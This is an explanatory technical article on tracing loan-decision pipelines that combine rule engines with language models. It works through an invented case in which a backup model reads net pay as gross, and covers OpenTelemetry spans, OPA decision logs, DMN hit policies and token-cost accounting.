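# Tracing AI Decision Pipelines That Combine Rules and Language Models

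## What is an AI decision pipeline, and what does it mean to trace one?

An AI decision pipeline is a sequence of software steps that ends in a decision about a case, such as a loan application, an insurance claim or a request for a benefit. Some steps apply rules that people have written down. Others call a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read a document or draft a letter. Tracing a pipeline means recording the steps it took on one case and how they connect, so that someone can later follow the case from application to outcome. Engineers developed tracing in the 2000s to find slow or broken parts in large web services. Tracing decisions about people is newer, and some of the practices carried over from web services are poorly suited to it.

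### Why organisations combine rules and models

The rules usually run in a rule engine, software that applies explicit, human-written rules to the facts of a case. Given the same facts, it reaches the same result each time, and it can list the rules that led there. A language model can read a scanned payslip, which a rule engine cannot, but its output sometimes includes details that are not in the document, and a confidently worded misreading looks much like a correct reading.

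A lender could write its rules into the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each case, instead of using a rule engine. Whether that works depends a good deal on how many rules there are. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, compared the two designs on synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. All 770 runs ended in the right decision when executable rules picked each question and the model only phrased it and judged the reply. A model that applied the same rules by itself got 39 of 60 interviews right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96, and 45 of those 50 errors were unsafe. With 48 questions or fewer, the difference was too small to measure. On an easy review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the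 combination.

Most of these measurements used one family of models, and the researchers tested their own rule engine, so the figure of 64 is not a reliable basis for planning. Their other reasons for a hybrid are stronger, and all of them apply to lending. Some decisions must come with a proof or an audit trail, and some actions must never happen, whatever the model proposes. Somebody also has to check each rule change before it takes effect, which is hard to do when the rule is a paragraph in a prompt.

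### Four common arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the rules run first, settle the cases they cover and pass the rest to the model. In the version that Handschuh and colleagues describe, the rule engine returns true, false or unknown, and only the unknown cases go to the model. The model's assessment then goes to a human officer as a note and does not decide the case. A lender could use this arrangement to reject applicants under 18 without paying for a model call. The trace of such a rejection is complete without a model record, because the model was never called.

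Rules can also check the answer or action that a model proposes, and then accept it, reject it with a reason, or narrow it. Engineers often call such a check a guardrail, though they also use the word for checks on a model's input and for checks that themselves use a model. A rule of this kind stops only the failures that its author foresaw. For document reading, Handschuh and colleagues have the model return each value with a verbatim quotation, which ordinary code then searches for in the document. The search catches invented text but not a real number from the wrong line of the page. The catalogue lists "plausible but wrong" as the one kind of failure that nobody can detect from the reply itself.

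Sometimes the rules make the decision and the language model only explains it, by turning the result and its reasons into a letter. That letter could contradict the decision or add reasons that played no part in it. One safeguard is to accept the letter only if it contains the decision word, but a simple search for "admitted" would also accept a letter that says "not admitted".

A pipeline is hardest to check afterwards when the model chooses which rules apply. A person asks something in their own words, the model maps the request to one operation from a closed list, and the rule engine carries it out. If the model picks the wrong operation, the engine still carries it out correctly. For example, if the model labels a self-employed applicant as an employee, the engine applies the income rules for employees, and its log shows no error. As their main safeguard, Handschuh and colleagues propose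 translating the chosen query back into ordinary language and showing it to the person.

### A loan application that goes wrong

Real pipelines mix these arrangements, as does this invented example. An applicant declares a gross monthly income of €3,200, and the application passes the lender's eligibility rules. The pipeline then calls a language model to read the payslip, but the model does not respond within the time limit, so the pipeline switches to a backup model. This switch is a fallback, which is a move to another path when the intended step fails or is refused.

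The backup model extracts €2,300 from the payslip. This is the applicant's net pay, after tax and contributions, but the applicant declared gross pay. Rule R-114 fires, meaning that its conditions hold and it takes effect, if the declared income and the payslip income differ by more than 10%. They differ by €900, or 28% of the declared figure, so the rule fires and the application goes to a human reviewer, who trusts the model's figure and declines the loan.

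Most of this pipeline worked. The fallback kept the application moving after the time-out, and R-114 did what its author intended with the two numbers it received. A search for the quotation would have passed, because "2,300" was on the page. The backup model made one mistake when it misinterpreted a number. The reviewer was in a position to notice the mistake but did not question it.

### What separate logs leave open

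Engineers keep several kinds of records about running software. A log is a series of time-stamped entries that a component writes as events happen. A metric is a number measured over many cases, such as the share of model calls that time out. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a product from the authors' own company, points out that metrics for language models also cover the running cost of the calls. A trace follows one case through all the components that handled it.

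Suppose the lender has logs and metrics but no traces. The rule engine's log shows that the eligibility rules passed and that R-114 fired. The model log shows a time-out and then an answer of €2,300. The case-management system shows that a reviewer refused the application, and a dashboard shows one more time-out. These records are all accurate, but none of them connects the model's answer to the rule, or the rule to the refusal. When the applicant complains, an investigator can try to match the entries by time stamp, but would be guessing because dozens of payslips were in progress at the same moment.

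The problem gets worse if something between the components alters the data. Handschuh and colleagues found this in the code of a hackathon system in which a model acted as judge and rules acted on its verdicts. A function rewrote some verdicts before the rules received them. It changed "unclear" to "yes" or "no" by matching patterns in the text, and it recorded a "yes" when it could not reach the model. In such cases, someone who examined only the rules' side of the system would have seen a "yes" that no model had given.

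### From X-Trace to OpenTelemetry

The difficulty is older than language models. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) illustrated it with Wikipedia, which in 2006 ran on 33 web caches, 4 load balancers, 105 web servers and 14 database servers. If a user edited a page, reloaded it and got the old version, some cache was returning a stale copy, and the operators had to find out which one. Even where they had kept logs, they had no common way to tell which entries belonged to that user's request. X-Trace attached an identifier to the request at the start and had every component pass it on, along with a note of which operation had led to which. An operator could then rebuild the whole tree of operations from the components' reports.

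*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that Google built on similar ideas and had already run for over two years. The paper distinguishes two ways of connecting scattered records. One is to infer the connections statistically from when messages were sent and received. This requires no change to the programs, but it needs a lot of data to become accurate, and it is hard to see how it could establish what happened to one particular applicant. The other is to tag all the records from one request with the same identifier. Google chose tags, and limited the work by putting the tracing code into a few libraries that nearly all its programs already used.

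Dapper called the unit of work a span, and OpenTelemetry now uses the same term. OpenTelemetry is an open standard and software for producing and transporting traces, metrics and logs. It began in 2019 as a merger of the OpenTracing and OpenCensus projects.

### Spans, identifiers and trace context

A span is the record of one operation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a page of the project's documentation, it has a name, a start and an end time, and attributes, which are labelled values such as a customer number. It also carries three identifiers:

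- its own span identifier;
- the identifier of its parent, usually the operation that called it;
- a trace identifier, which all spans of the same request share.

The span without a parent is the root. In the loan case, the root would cover the whole process of handling the application, and the model call that timed out would be one of its children.

This only works if the identifiers travel with the work. The set that one component hands to the next is the trace context, and W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that maintains the web's common formats, fixes how to write it in a web request. The request carries a header called `traceparent`, for example:

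`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The leading `00` is the version of the format. The long string is the 16-byte trace identifier, written as 32 characters. The next string is the 8-byte identifier of the calling span. The final `01` is a flag that means the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. A model service that receives this header keeps the trace identifier, records the caller's span as the parent of its own, and puts its own span identifier into the header of any further call it makes. If a component drops the header, the trace breaks at that point because later components have nothing to attach their spans to.

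Tracing can also use a system's existing logs. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains that software can write the trace and span identifiers into ordinary log entries, so that entries in the rule log and the model log for the same decision share a trace identifier.

That number links R-114 and the reading of €2,300 to the same application, but it doesn't show that the rule used the reading. A parent link records which operation led to which, but a span can have only one parent, and R-114 drew on both the form and the payslip. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledged that their tree could not naturally represent requests that merge at one point. OpenTelemetry's span links partly solve this problem by connecting a span to any number of others, including spans in another trace. They would also be useful when a reviewer opens the case the next day.

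A trace also does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Each OpenTelemetry span has a status, and the default, "Unset", means that the operation finished without an error. The backup model's call would have that status because it returned a well-formed number in good time. Similarly, Steinder and Franke (2026) note in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that the code 200, which web services use to report success, is no evidence that a language model's answer is correct. They add that a fault can surface long after it occurs, as when a stale record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. The loan case follows a similar pattern over a shorter distance. The time-out is the operation that stands out in the trace, though it harmed nobody by itself.

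Google designed Dapper to find slow services, and two limits on what it recorded make it poorly suited to explaining a refusal. Sigelman and colleagues found that tracing one request in thousands was enough for many uses, but a declined applicant needs the trace of one specific request. Dapper also stored the names of the procedures that programs called but, for privacy, none of the data that passed between them. A similar trace of the loan would show a call to the backup model and how long it took, but not the €2,300. Developers at Google could choose to add such details as annotations, and developers who use OpenTelemetry can choose to add them as attributes.

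## What does a rule engine record about its decisions?

To explain why R-114 sent the loan application to a reviewer, an investigator needs to know which rules took effect, which facts they applied to and which version of the rules was in force. Rule engines differ in how much of this they record. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine, writes an entry for each decision once its operator turns on decision logging. With Drools, an older open-source engine for Java programs, users have to add their own code to do most of the recording.

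Companies mostly use Open Policy Agent (OPA) to decide whether a person or program may do something, such as open a file. The online retailer Zalando runs it inside the software that routes its web traffic. Zalando's *Open Policy Agent in Skipper Ingress* (2024) describes sending spans for the decisions to a tracing service and decision logs to the product that manages the rules. According to OPA's *Monitoring*, the span includes the log entry's identifier only if decision logging is on.

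### An entry for rule R-114

A lending rule works in the same way as an access rule, in that a program sends OPA some facts and gets an answer back. In Rego, the language of OPA's rules, R-114 could look like this:

```
default review := false

# METADATA
# labels:
#   rule: R-114
review if {
    abs(input.declared_income - input.payslip_income) > 0.1 * input.declared_income
}
```

The lines that start with `#` attach a label to the rule. For the application in the loan case, OPA would write roughly this entry (some fields are left out):

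```
{
  "decision_id": "5d0e7c1a-3b52-4f6e-9a47-c2f1d08b6e93",
  "trace_id": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c",
  "span_id": "4bf1c7a09e2d6358",
  "bundles": {"lending": {"revision": "2026-11-03.2"}},
  "path": "lending/review",
  "input": {"declared_income": 3200, "payslip_income": 2300},
  "result": true,
  "rule_labels": [{"rule": "R-114"}],
  "timestamp": "2026-11-17T10:42:07Z"
}
```

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* defines each field. The `decision_id` is unique to this decision. The `trace_id` and `span_id` follow the W3C format.

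OPA downloads its rules in packages called bundles, and `revision` gives the version of the bundle OPA was using when it made the decision. The date of a rule change does not reliably show which version applied, because each running copy of OPA waits 60 to 120 seconds between downloads by default, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*. For a minute or two after a change, two copies may apply different rules to similar applicants. The entry does not contain the rules themselves, so the revision number is of little use if the lender has deleted its old bundles.

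The `path` identifies the decision that the calling program requested, `input` holds the facts it sent, and `result` is the decision OPA returned. Here the input includes the figure 2,300, labeled `payslip_income`. The entry does not show that a backup model extracted the figure or that it is net pay, because the calling program did not send that information. How much a reader can learn from the log therefore depends on how the lender's programmers designed the input. If they had compared the two incomes in their own code and sent OPA only "mismatch: true", the entry would not contain either income.

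Open Policy Agent's logs only recently began to list the rules that succeeded. In version 1.7.1, from July 2025, the log format in *package logs* had no field for this list, so a reader who saw `"result": true` had to work out which rule was responsible. Version 1.17 introduced `rule_labels` in 2026. The current format also has an `ids` field for rules that the author has given an identifier.

OPA merges identical sets of labels into one entry, so if R-114 and a second rule both carry only "team: credit", the log shows that label once whether one rule succeeded or both. A label unique to R-114 avoids this and lets the lender count how often the rule succeeds. Even then, the list includes every labelled rule that succeeded, without identifying which of them determined the result.

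Some rules depend on more than their input. Rego has functions whose results can change between calls, such as `http.send`, which requests data from another web service. If a rule used it to fetch an applicant's credit score, the score could be different by the time the applicant complained. The field `nd_builtin_cache` records the arguments and result of each such call, so that someone can rerun the decision with the original values. The field is off by default, and OPA's log will not contain the old score unless the lender enabled it before the decision.

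The remaining fields, which mostly help engineers, include timings, the address of the calling program and a request number that links the entry to other logs from the same copy of OPA. Operators can also have OPA copy chosen HTTP headers into the entry. A lender could put the application number in one of these headers and then search the log for it.

### What counts as a hit in a decision table

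In OPA, a rule either succeeds or does not. The term "hit" comes from decision tables, where each row is a rule. According to Sitecore's *Applying a hit policy to a decision table*, the input hits a rule by satisfying its condition, but a setting called the hit policy determines whether the rule's output counts.

Hit policies are part of DMN (Decision Model and Notation), a standard for describing decisions. Suppose the lender replaced R-114 with this table:

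| Row | Difference between declared and payslip income | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 10% | human review |
| 2 | more than 20% | ask for a second payslip |
| 3 | more than 50% | fraud check |

The applicant's difference is 28%, which satisfies rows 1 and 2. The result depends on the table's hit policy. Camunda, a company whose software runs DMN tables, defines the options in its documentation page *Hit policy*. Under "unique", the default, at most one row may match, so this application violates the policy and exposes a mistake in the table. Under "first", the result is the output of the first matching row, "human review". Under "collect", the result is a list of both outputs in arbitrary order.

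Suppose the lender chose "first" and kept only the result. Its records would show "human review" for both this applicant and one whose incomes differed by 11%. They would not show that row 2 had also matched. If someone later moved row 2 to the top, the same application would result in a request for a second payslip, although no condition had changed.

A policy called "any" hides more, because it allows several rows to match as long as they all give the same output, and it returns the output of just one. In Camunda's example, the table refuses a request for leave if the employee has no vacation days left or is still on probation. If both apply and the record names only the probation row, the employee might wait for probation to end, apply again and be refused for having no days left. The same could happen to a loan applicant with two problems.

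"Collect" can also combine the outputs into one number. In Camunda's salary bonus example, an employee with three and a half years of service matches three rows, and the table adds their outputs to get 600. Someone who sees only the 600 needs the table and the employee's length of service to find out which rows contributed. This difficulty is common because eight of the eleven hit policies in Camunda's *Choosing the DMN hit policy* produce a single result. A record of a table decision should therefore list every row that matched, the hit policy and the version of the table.

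### When one rule triggers another

Drools keeps its facts in a store called the working memory and compares them with the conditions of its rules. When a rule matches, Drools puts it on a list called the agenda, and the rule can then fire, meaning its action runs. That action may add a new fact that makes further rules match, a process called forward chaining. In one example from Apache KIE's manual, *Drools rule engine*, one rule works out from a person's age that the person is an adult, and another issues an adult bus pass to anyone the first rule has marked as an adult.

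In the loan case, R-114 could add the fact "income mismatch", and a more general rule, R-201, could send every application with that fact to a reviewer. A log that lists only R-201 would be accurate but would not contain the two incomes. To trace the decision back to the incomes, an investigator would need a record that R-114 fired, that it added the fact, and that R-201 used the fact.

The final state of the working memory can't replace such a record, because Drools also removes facts. If a rule adds a fact through what the manual calls a logical insertion, Drools withdraws the fact once the rule's conditions no longer hold. For example, if an employee corrects the payslip figure to €3,200 while the session is still open, the "income mismatch" fact disappears. The working memory then looks as if the incomes had always agreed, even though the application may already be with a reviewer.

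How easily someone can repeat a decision depends on the type of session. A stateless session discards its data after each run, so its results depend only on the rules and that run's data. The manual suggests it for tasks such as checking mortgage eligibility. A stateful session keeps facts from earlier runs, so repeating one decision may require the session's whole history.

Drools users record what the engine does by adding listeners, pieces of code that the engine calls when certain events occur. Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Decision engine event listeners and debug logging*, from the manual of a product based on Drools, lists separate events for adding a fact, creating a match, cancelling a match, and the moments before and after a rule fires. A rule can match and never fire, for example because another rule changed the facts first. Whether that counts as a hit depends on which events the programmer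 chose to record.

The listener in a tutorial on Baeldung, a website for Java programmers, records only the event after firing and collects the names of the fired rules. The names show that R-114 and R-201 fired, but they don't show why without the facts. The listener also appears to keep the list in its own memory. Red Hat's *Chapter 87*, the corresponding chapter in another manual, advises against this because the engine can destroy and recreate a listener at any time. It also tells programmers to keep listeners short and not to contact other systems from them, though it allows simple logging. A lender that needs these records should have the listener write each event to a log immediately.

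### Rules that did not fire

An OPA entry lists only the rules that succeeded, so a rule can be missing for several reasons. If the lender had rejected the applicant for being under 18, the pipeline would have stopped before OPA compared the incomes, and R-114 would not appear in any entry. R-114 would also be missing if OPA had compared the incomes and found them close enough.

Missing data can have the same effect. If no model could read the payslip, `payslip_income` would be absent, so the comparison in R-114 would have no value and the rule would not succeed. OPA would return the default, `false`, just as it does for an applicant whose incomes agree. A reader could tell the two cases apart only by checking whether `input` contains `payslip_income`.

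Rego's `not` can also produce unexpected results, as OPA's developers described when they released version 1.17. An author might write a rule that refers an application if the payslip figure is not plausible, and expect it to cover applications without a figure. But if the plausibility check first passes the figure through another function, a missing figure makes the whole rule fail, and OPA does not refer the application. Version 1.17 has an optional import that makes such a rule succeed. The same rule text can therefore produce opposite results depending on whether the file includes that import, which is another reason to keep old bundles.

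It is easier to find out afterwards that a rule nearly fired. Had the model extracted €2,890, the difference would have been €310, or 9.7% of the declared income, and R-114 would not have fired. The entry would not show how close it came, but anyone with the input and the rule could calculate it. Some engines record the conditions that failed as well as those that matched. In its documentation, *Decision Logs*, Rulebricks promises to do this for every execution. But on most plans it keeps these logs for no more than 90 days, and a complaint about a loan could easily arrive later.

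The log does not contain the reason for a rule, and no calculation can recover it. Someone at the lender chose 10% as the threshold, perhaps after a study of past fraud or perhaps because it was a round number. Open Policy Agent's *Rego* shows a partial remedy, in which a rule returns its own description as part of the result. In the example, the result includes the sentence "Numbers may not be higher than 5". For R-114, a description would give the reviewer a readable explanation of what the rule checks. It would explain the choice of 10% only if the rule's author had included the reason, so the lender needs to keep the rationale elsewhere and link it to the version of the rule.

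### How entries change or disappear before storage

Even a well-designed entry may not reach storage intact. Some changes are deliberate because loan applications contain private facts. Before OPA sends an entry, it applies a masking policy that can delete or overwrite parts of the input, the result and the cached function results. OPA lists deleted fields under `erased` and overwritten ones under `masked`. If the lender deletes `payslip_income`, an investigator can still see that R-114 succeeded and that someone chose to remove the figure, but can no longer check the calculation or discover that the model had read the net pay. A cautious privacy officer would remove this figure, even though it is the most useful number in the log in this case. The lender could instead mask the applicant's name and keep the incomes, or store the full input separately with stricter access.

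Overwriting can also add a field, because OPA creates the field if the input did not include it. If a masking rule always writes "REDACTED" into `payslip_income`, an application with no payslip reading looks like one with a hidden reading, and the investigator loses the only clue to why R-114 did not fire. The documentation shows a safer rule that overwrites a field only if it exists.

Drop rules remove whole entries. One example in the documentation discards every decision in which a certain rule allowed a request. To save storage, a lender might drop the entries for applications that passed without review. A declined applicant's entry would remain, but nobody could compare it with the entries of similar applicants who were accepted, which may be the best way to show that the decline was unusual. If tracing is on, a span with the decision identifier may be the only remaining sign of a dropped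 entry.

Other losses depend on how busy the system is. OPA collects entries in memory and by default uploads them every 5 to 10 minutes, so a crash could destroy several minutes of entries. It retries failed uploads. Operators can limit either the number of entries OPA accepts per second or the size of the buffer in bytes, but not both. With a rate limit, OPA drops any entries above the limit, and with a size limit, it drops the oldest. Neither loss is random, because a rate limit removes entries from the busiest moments and a full buffer loses the decisions made early in an outage of the log server. The default buffer has no size limit, so if the log server stays unavailable for long enough, the program can run out of memory and lose every entry it was holding.

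If an entry with cached function results exceeds the upload limit (32,768 bytes after compression by default), OPA removes the cache and sends the rest. The decision stays on record, but nobody can replay it faithfully if it depended on a credit score from another service. The documented format has no field that marks this removal, so an entry may lack a cache because the rule made no such call, caching was off, or the cache was too large.

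OPA counts the log data it drops. A sample report in Open Policy Agent's *Status* shows two dropped entries and one dropped cache. The lender can tell from such totals that its log is incomplete, but not which applications are affected.

In May 2026, Zalando's engineers added an option to write decision logs in the background, so that slow storage would not delay responses to users (note reproduced in Coveralls, *Async decision logging for OPA*, 2026). The new code held entries in a limited buffer and discarded new ones when it was full, with only a warning in the program's own log. Six days later, the engineers added their own counter of discarded entries so that they could set an alarm on the losses (Coveralls, *Add decision_log.dropped counter for async decision logging*, 2026). Another of their notes on Coveralls describes a worse fault, which they also fixed. A single logging call that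 never finished could block the background process, and the software then dropped every new entry until someone restarted it.

The engineers at Zalando accepted possible gaps in the log to keep responses fast, which makes sense for a busy website. A lender can accept slower responses, because an applicant would hardly notice an extra second before a loan decision but could lose the means to contest it if the log entry were missing. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes a commercial version of OPA that can buffer entries on disk or not buffer them at all, and slows down incoming work when its memory buffer is full.

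## What does a language model call record, and what do token counts show?

The rule engine's entry for R-114 contains the figure 2,300 but not its origin. The span for the call to the backup model should record that origin, if the lender's software creates such a span. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions standardize the names and meanings of span attributes. A working group started on the conventions for generative AI in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by the database company Greptime.

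### The fields of a model call

Under the conventions, the call that read the payslip would produce roughly this span (model and provider names invented, some fields left out):

```
{
  "name": "chat reader-b",
  "trace_id": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c",
  "start": "2026-11-17T10:41:58Z",
  "end": "2026-11-17T10:42:03Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "chat",
    "gen_ai.provider.name": "provider-b",
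    "gen_ai.request.model": "reader-b",
    "gen_ai.request.temperature": 0.0,
    "gen_ai.request.max_tokens": 500,
    "gen_ai.response.model": "reader-b-2026-09-14",
    "gen_ai.response.finish_reasons": ["stop"],
    "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens": 6200,
    "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 180
  }
}
```

A token is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, often part of a word. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and zero is the setting for the least randomness. The finish reason "stop" usually means that the model ended its answer by itself. If it had reached the limit of 500 tokens, the reason would be "length", and the answer would probably break off in the middle.

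OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sorts the fields into four levels:

| Level | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Required | operation, provider |
| Required under a condition | requested model (if available), type of error (if the call failed), random seed (if the request included one) |
| Recommended | model that answered, temperature and similar settings, finish reasons, token counts |
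| Opt-in | instructions, input messages, answers |

A span can therefore meet every requirement without including token counts or the name of the model that answered. A lender that buys a tracing product "compatible with OpenTelemetry" should check real spans for those fields before relying on them.

The model that answers a call can differ from the one requested, even when nothing has gone wrong. In Greptime's example, a program requests `gpt-4o` and gets its answer from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. A few months later, the short name may point to a newer version. If the lender recorded only the short name, nobody could tell later which version had confused net with gross pay, or whether the same version had processed other applications.

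The provider field can name the wrong company. Many companies offer their models through the interface that OpenAI designed, so the tracing code may recognise OpenAI's software library and record "openai" even when another company runs the model. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and suggests that the model names and server address may help identify the real system. A lender that relies on the provider field alone could be wrong about which company received the applicant's payslip.

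### Prompts and answers as a choice

The example span contains neither the payslip nor the answer of €2,300. Under the conventions, tracing code should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in. These texts are often long, which raises storage costs, and private, which can bring the traces under privacy rules. A payslip contains a name, an employer and a salary, which an engineer investigating a slow server does not need to see.

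Traces also tend to be sent further than their owners realise. *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank whose tracing software had copied a program's start command, including a password, into data attached to every span. The spans went to an outside monitoring company, although nobody at the bank had decided to log the password. Payslips in prompts would be sent out in the same way.

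The conventions offer three patterns:

- record no text, which is the default;
- record it on the span, which suits test systems or storage that complies with privacy rules;
- store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span.

The default is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know why a service is slow, but in the loan case it removes the best evidence. The lender should therefore choose the third pattern, which lets it restrict the texts to people who handle complaints. The conventions recommend uploading the texts even for traces that the lender does not keep, but they did not specify how to record the reference to the uploaded texts. Before the conventions moved to a new location, that part of the page contained only a "TODO", so each lender or vendor would invent its own field.

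Storing the model's exact answer helps the lender find mistakes. If the backup model returned "Net pay: 2,300" and the lender's code passed on only the number, the original answer would make the mistake obvious. Greptime and a December post by the developer Dan Holloran give different names for the setting that turns on text capture, so the lender should also send a test call and check that the text arrives.

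### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions were part of its general conventions until June 2026, when version 1.42.0 moved them to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that on 21 August the repository had no official release and was labelled "Development", which means that names can still change. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that everything in the repository still had that label on 4 December.

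Every version of the conventions from 1.37 to 1.41 changed something in the AI part. For example, version 1.40 added the fields for cached tokens, and 1.41 added the one for reasoning tokens. Greptime still considered the conventions a reasonable bet to build on, because the core concepts had settled. That seems right about the concepts, but the names have not settled, and Wang and Holloran both advise users to pin the version they use.

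### How a renamed field empties a chart

Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Suppose that before this change, the lender had built a chart counting the spans in which `gen_ai.system` is "provider-b". Provider B supplies only the backup model, so the chart shows roughly how often the main model fails.

An engineer then updates the tracing library and switches it to the new names. The spans are complete and the query is still valid, but the query no longer matches anything, so the line on the chart drops to zero. The team could easily conclude that the main model had stopped timing out. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) explains that an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. If the lender runs several programs and updates only one, the line falls part of the way, which is even harder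 to recognise as a fault.

The query may need a new value as well as the new field name. In OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute registry, the value for the company xAI is `xai` in the old field and `x_ai` in the new one.

OpenTelemetry asks the makers of existing libraries to keep the old names by default until the user sets an option for the latest ones. The lender can therefore choose when to switch, but the library stops writing the old names from then on. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal for the open-source website-building system Drupal, has the software write both sets of names until a later major version, which avoids the gap but duplicates some data. A program called Weaver can also check spans against the conventions, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes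 AI agents that use it to test the tracing code they write. The lender could add a simpler safeguard, a second chart that counts all model calls by span name. If that line stays level while the one for provider B drops to zero, someone should check the field names first.

Such differences persist. Holloran's code writes `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`, while the registry from before the move uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`. Old traces keep their old names, so a search through several years of loan decisions has to cover both names.

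### The cost of one call

Providers usually charge by the token, and more for output than for input. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, reading the payslip cost about two cents:

```
input:   6,200 × $3  / 1,000,000 = $0.0186
output:    180 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.0027
total:                             $0.0213
```

The answer made up 3% of the tokens and 13% of the cost.

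The registry has no field for cost. Holloran recommends keeping prices out of the spans and applying them in the query, because prices can change after the token counts are recorded. The monitoring company Coralogix instead includes dollar amounts in each span, according to its *Span attribute inventory*. Holloran's method makes mistakes easier to correct, but the price list needs dates. Without them, the calculated cost of a call from November 2026 would change every time the prices did.

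### Cached and reasoning tokens

Many prompts begin with the same long instructions. A provider can keep the processed form of that text in a cache and charge less when a later prompt reuses it. Suppose that 5,000 of the 6,200 input tokens were fixed instructions, and that the provider charged $0.30 per million for reading them from its cache:

```
uncached input:  1,200 × $3    / 1,000,000 = $0.0036
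cached input:    5,000 × $0.30 / 1,000,000 = $0.0015
output:            180 × $15   / 1,000,000 = $0.0027
total:                                       $0.0078
```

This calculation depends on how the provider defines "input tokens". Under the conventions, the input count should include cached tokens, which are also reported in a separate field. OpenAI's count includes them, as Holloran explains, but Anthropic's covers only uncached tokens. If provider B counted as Anthropic does and the lender's code copied its figures unchanged, the span would show 1,200 input tokens and 5,000 cached tokens. A query that subtracts cached tokens from input tokens would then price −3,800 tokens at the full rate and calculate a total cost of −$0.0072.

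A chart that ignores caching would multiply the token counts of 1,200 and 180 by the normal prices and show $0.0063. That is about a fifth too low, but it looks plausible, so people are less likely to notice the error than they would a negative cost. Holloran's remedy is to add up the provider's figures in the code that creates the span, so that every later query can use the same definition.

Some providers also charge for writing text to the cache. At an illustrative $3.75 per million tokens, the first call with these instructions would cost about 2.5 cents, which is more than it would cost without a cache. Only later calls would save money. Holloran's formula prices cache writes as normal input, so it would slightly underestimate the cost of a call that writes to the cache.

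Reasoning tokens raise the cost of a call. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the provider may not show this text to the customer. The conventions count these tokens as output and also record them in a separate field. If the backup model had written 1,500 reasoning tokens before its 180-token answer, the span should show 1,680 output tokens. At the original prices and without caching, the call would cost $0.0438, more than twice as much as without the reasoning. An analyst who added the reasoning field to the output field would count the 1,500 tokens twice. The reasoning token count also doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound or influenced the answer.

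According to Greptime, if a provider reports both the tokens used and the tokens billed, the token metric should contain the billed number. That number is right for accounting, but it may differ from how much text the model read.

### Missing counts

The first call in the loan case timed out. Its span would have a start, an end and the error type "timeout", but no token counts, because these normally arrive with the answer. The provider may still have read all 6,200 tokens before the call timed out. If it charged for them at the same prices, the two calls together cost $0.0399. A report that treats the missing count as zero would show only $0.0213.

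Zeros also distort averages. Suppose that 90 of 100 calls have 6,200 input tokens each and the other 10 time out. If the time-outs are recorded as zeros, the average falls to 5,580 and the prompts appear 10% shorter. Under the conventions, tracing code avoids this by omitting any count it cannot obtain efficiently. Whoever writes the query then has to leave the missing counts blank and state how many calls lack one.

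Token counts can also be missing for streamed answers, which arrive in pieces as the model generates them. Providers often send the counts with the last piece, so if the connection breaks just before the end, the lender has most of the answer but no token counts. The registry includes a field that marks streamed requests, which at least helps an analyst find these cases.

Even when a span includes a token count, the count can be too low if the call was retried. Holloran recommends using a single span for the whole call, including automatic retries, so that its duration is right. But his sample code takes the counts from the final response, so they omit any tokens that the provider billed for failed attempts. The lender could find the size of the gap by comparing the monthly invoice with the total across all spans, but this would not identify the calls responsible.

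Holloran's code treats an unreported cache count as zero and omits the field whenever the count is zero. A missing field in the span can therefore mean either that the provider found nothing in its cache or that it did not report a count.

### What token counts can and cannot reveal

A token count is useful once the lender knows what is normal for the task. If the instructions take 5,000 tokens and a payslip about 1,200, a call with 5,050 input tokens probably contained almost no payslip text. The scan may have been blank, or an earlier step may have cut the document off. The model might answer anyway, and the low count would then be one of the few signs that the text was missing. Counts can be compared only within one model because models divide text into tokens differently, so a different count from the backup model doesn't mean that it received a different payslip.

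Loops are easier to recognise because an AI agent, a program in which a model repeatedly chooses its next step, usually sends the whole history again with every call. In an example trace invented by Greptime, the first call has 1,523 input tokens and the second has 2,841, of which 1,523 came from the cache. The second prompt evidently repeated the whole first prompt and added 1,318 tokens. If an agent got stuck and each further call added the same number, the tenth call would have 13,385 input tokens, and the ten calls would total 74,540.

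Token counts can also show that someone has changed the instructions. If the input for every payslip grows by 300 tokens starting one afternoon, the likely cause is a longer prompt rather than a change in the payslips. The cached token count may also drop for a while, because caches generally reuse only text that matches an earlier prompt from the beginning.

In the loan case, replacing "gross" with "net" in the instruction to extract monthly pay would hardly change the token count, but the model would return the wrong figure for every applicant. The registry has a field for a prompt's name but not its version, so the lender should add its own version field and keep the old prompt texts.

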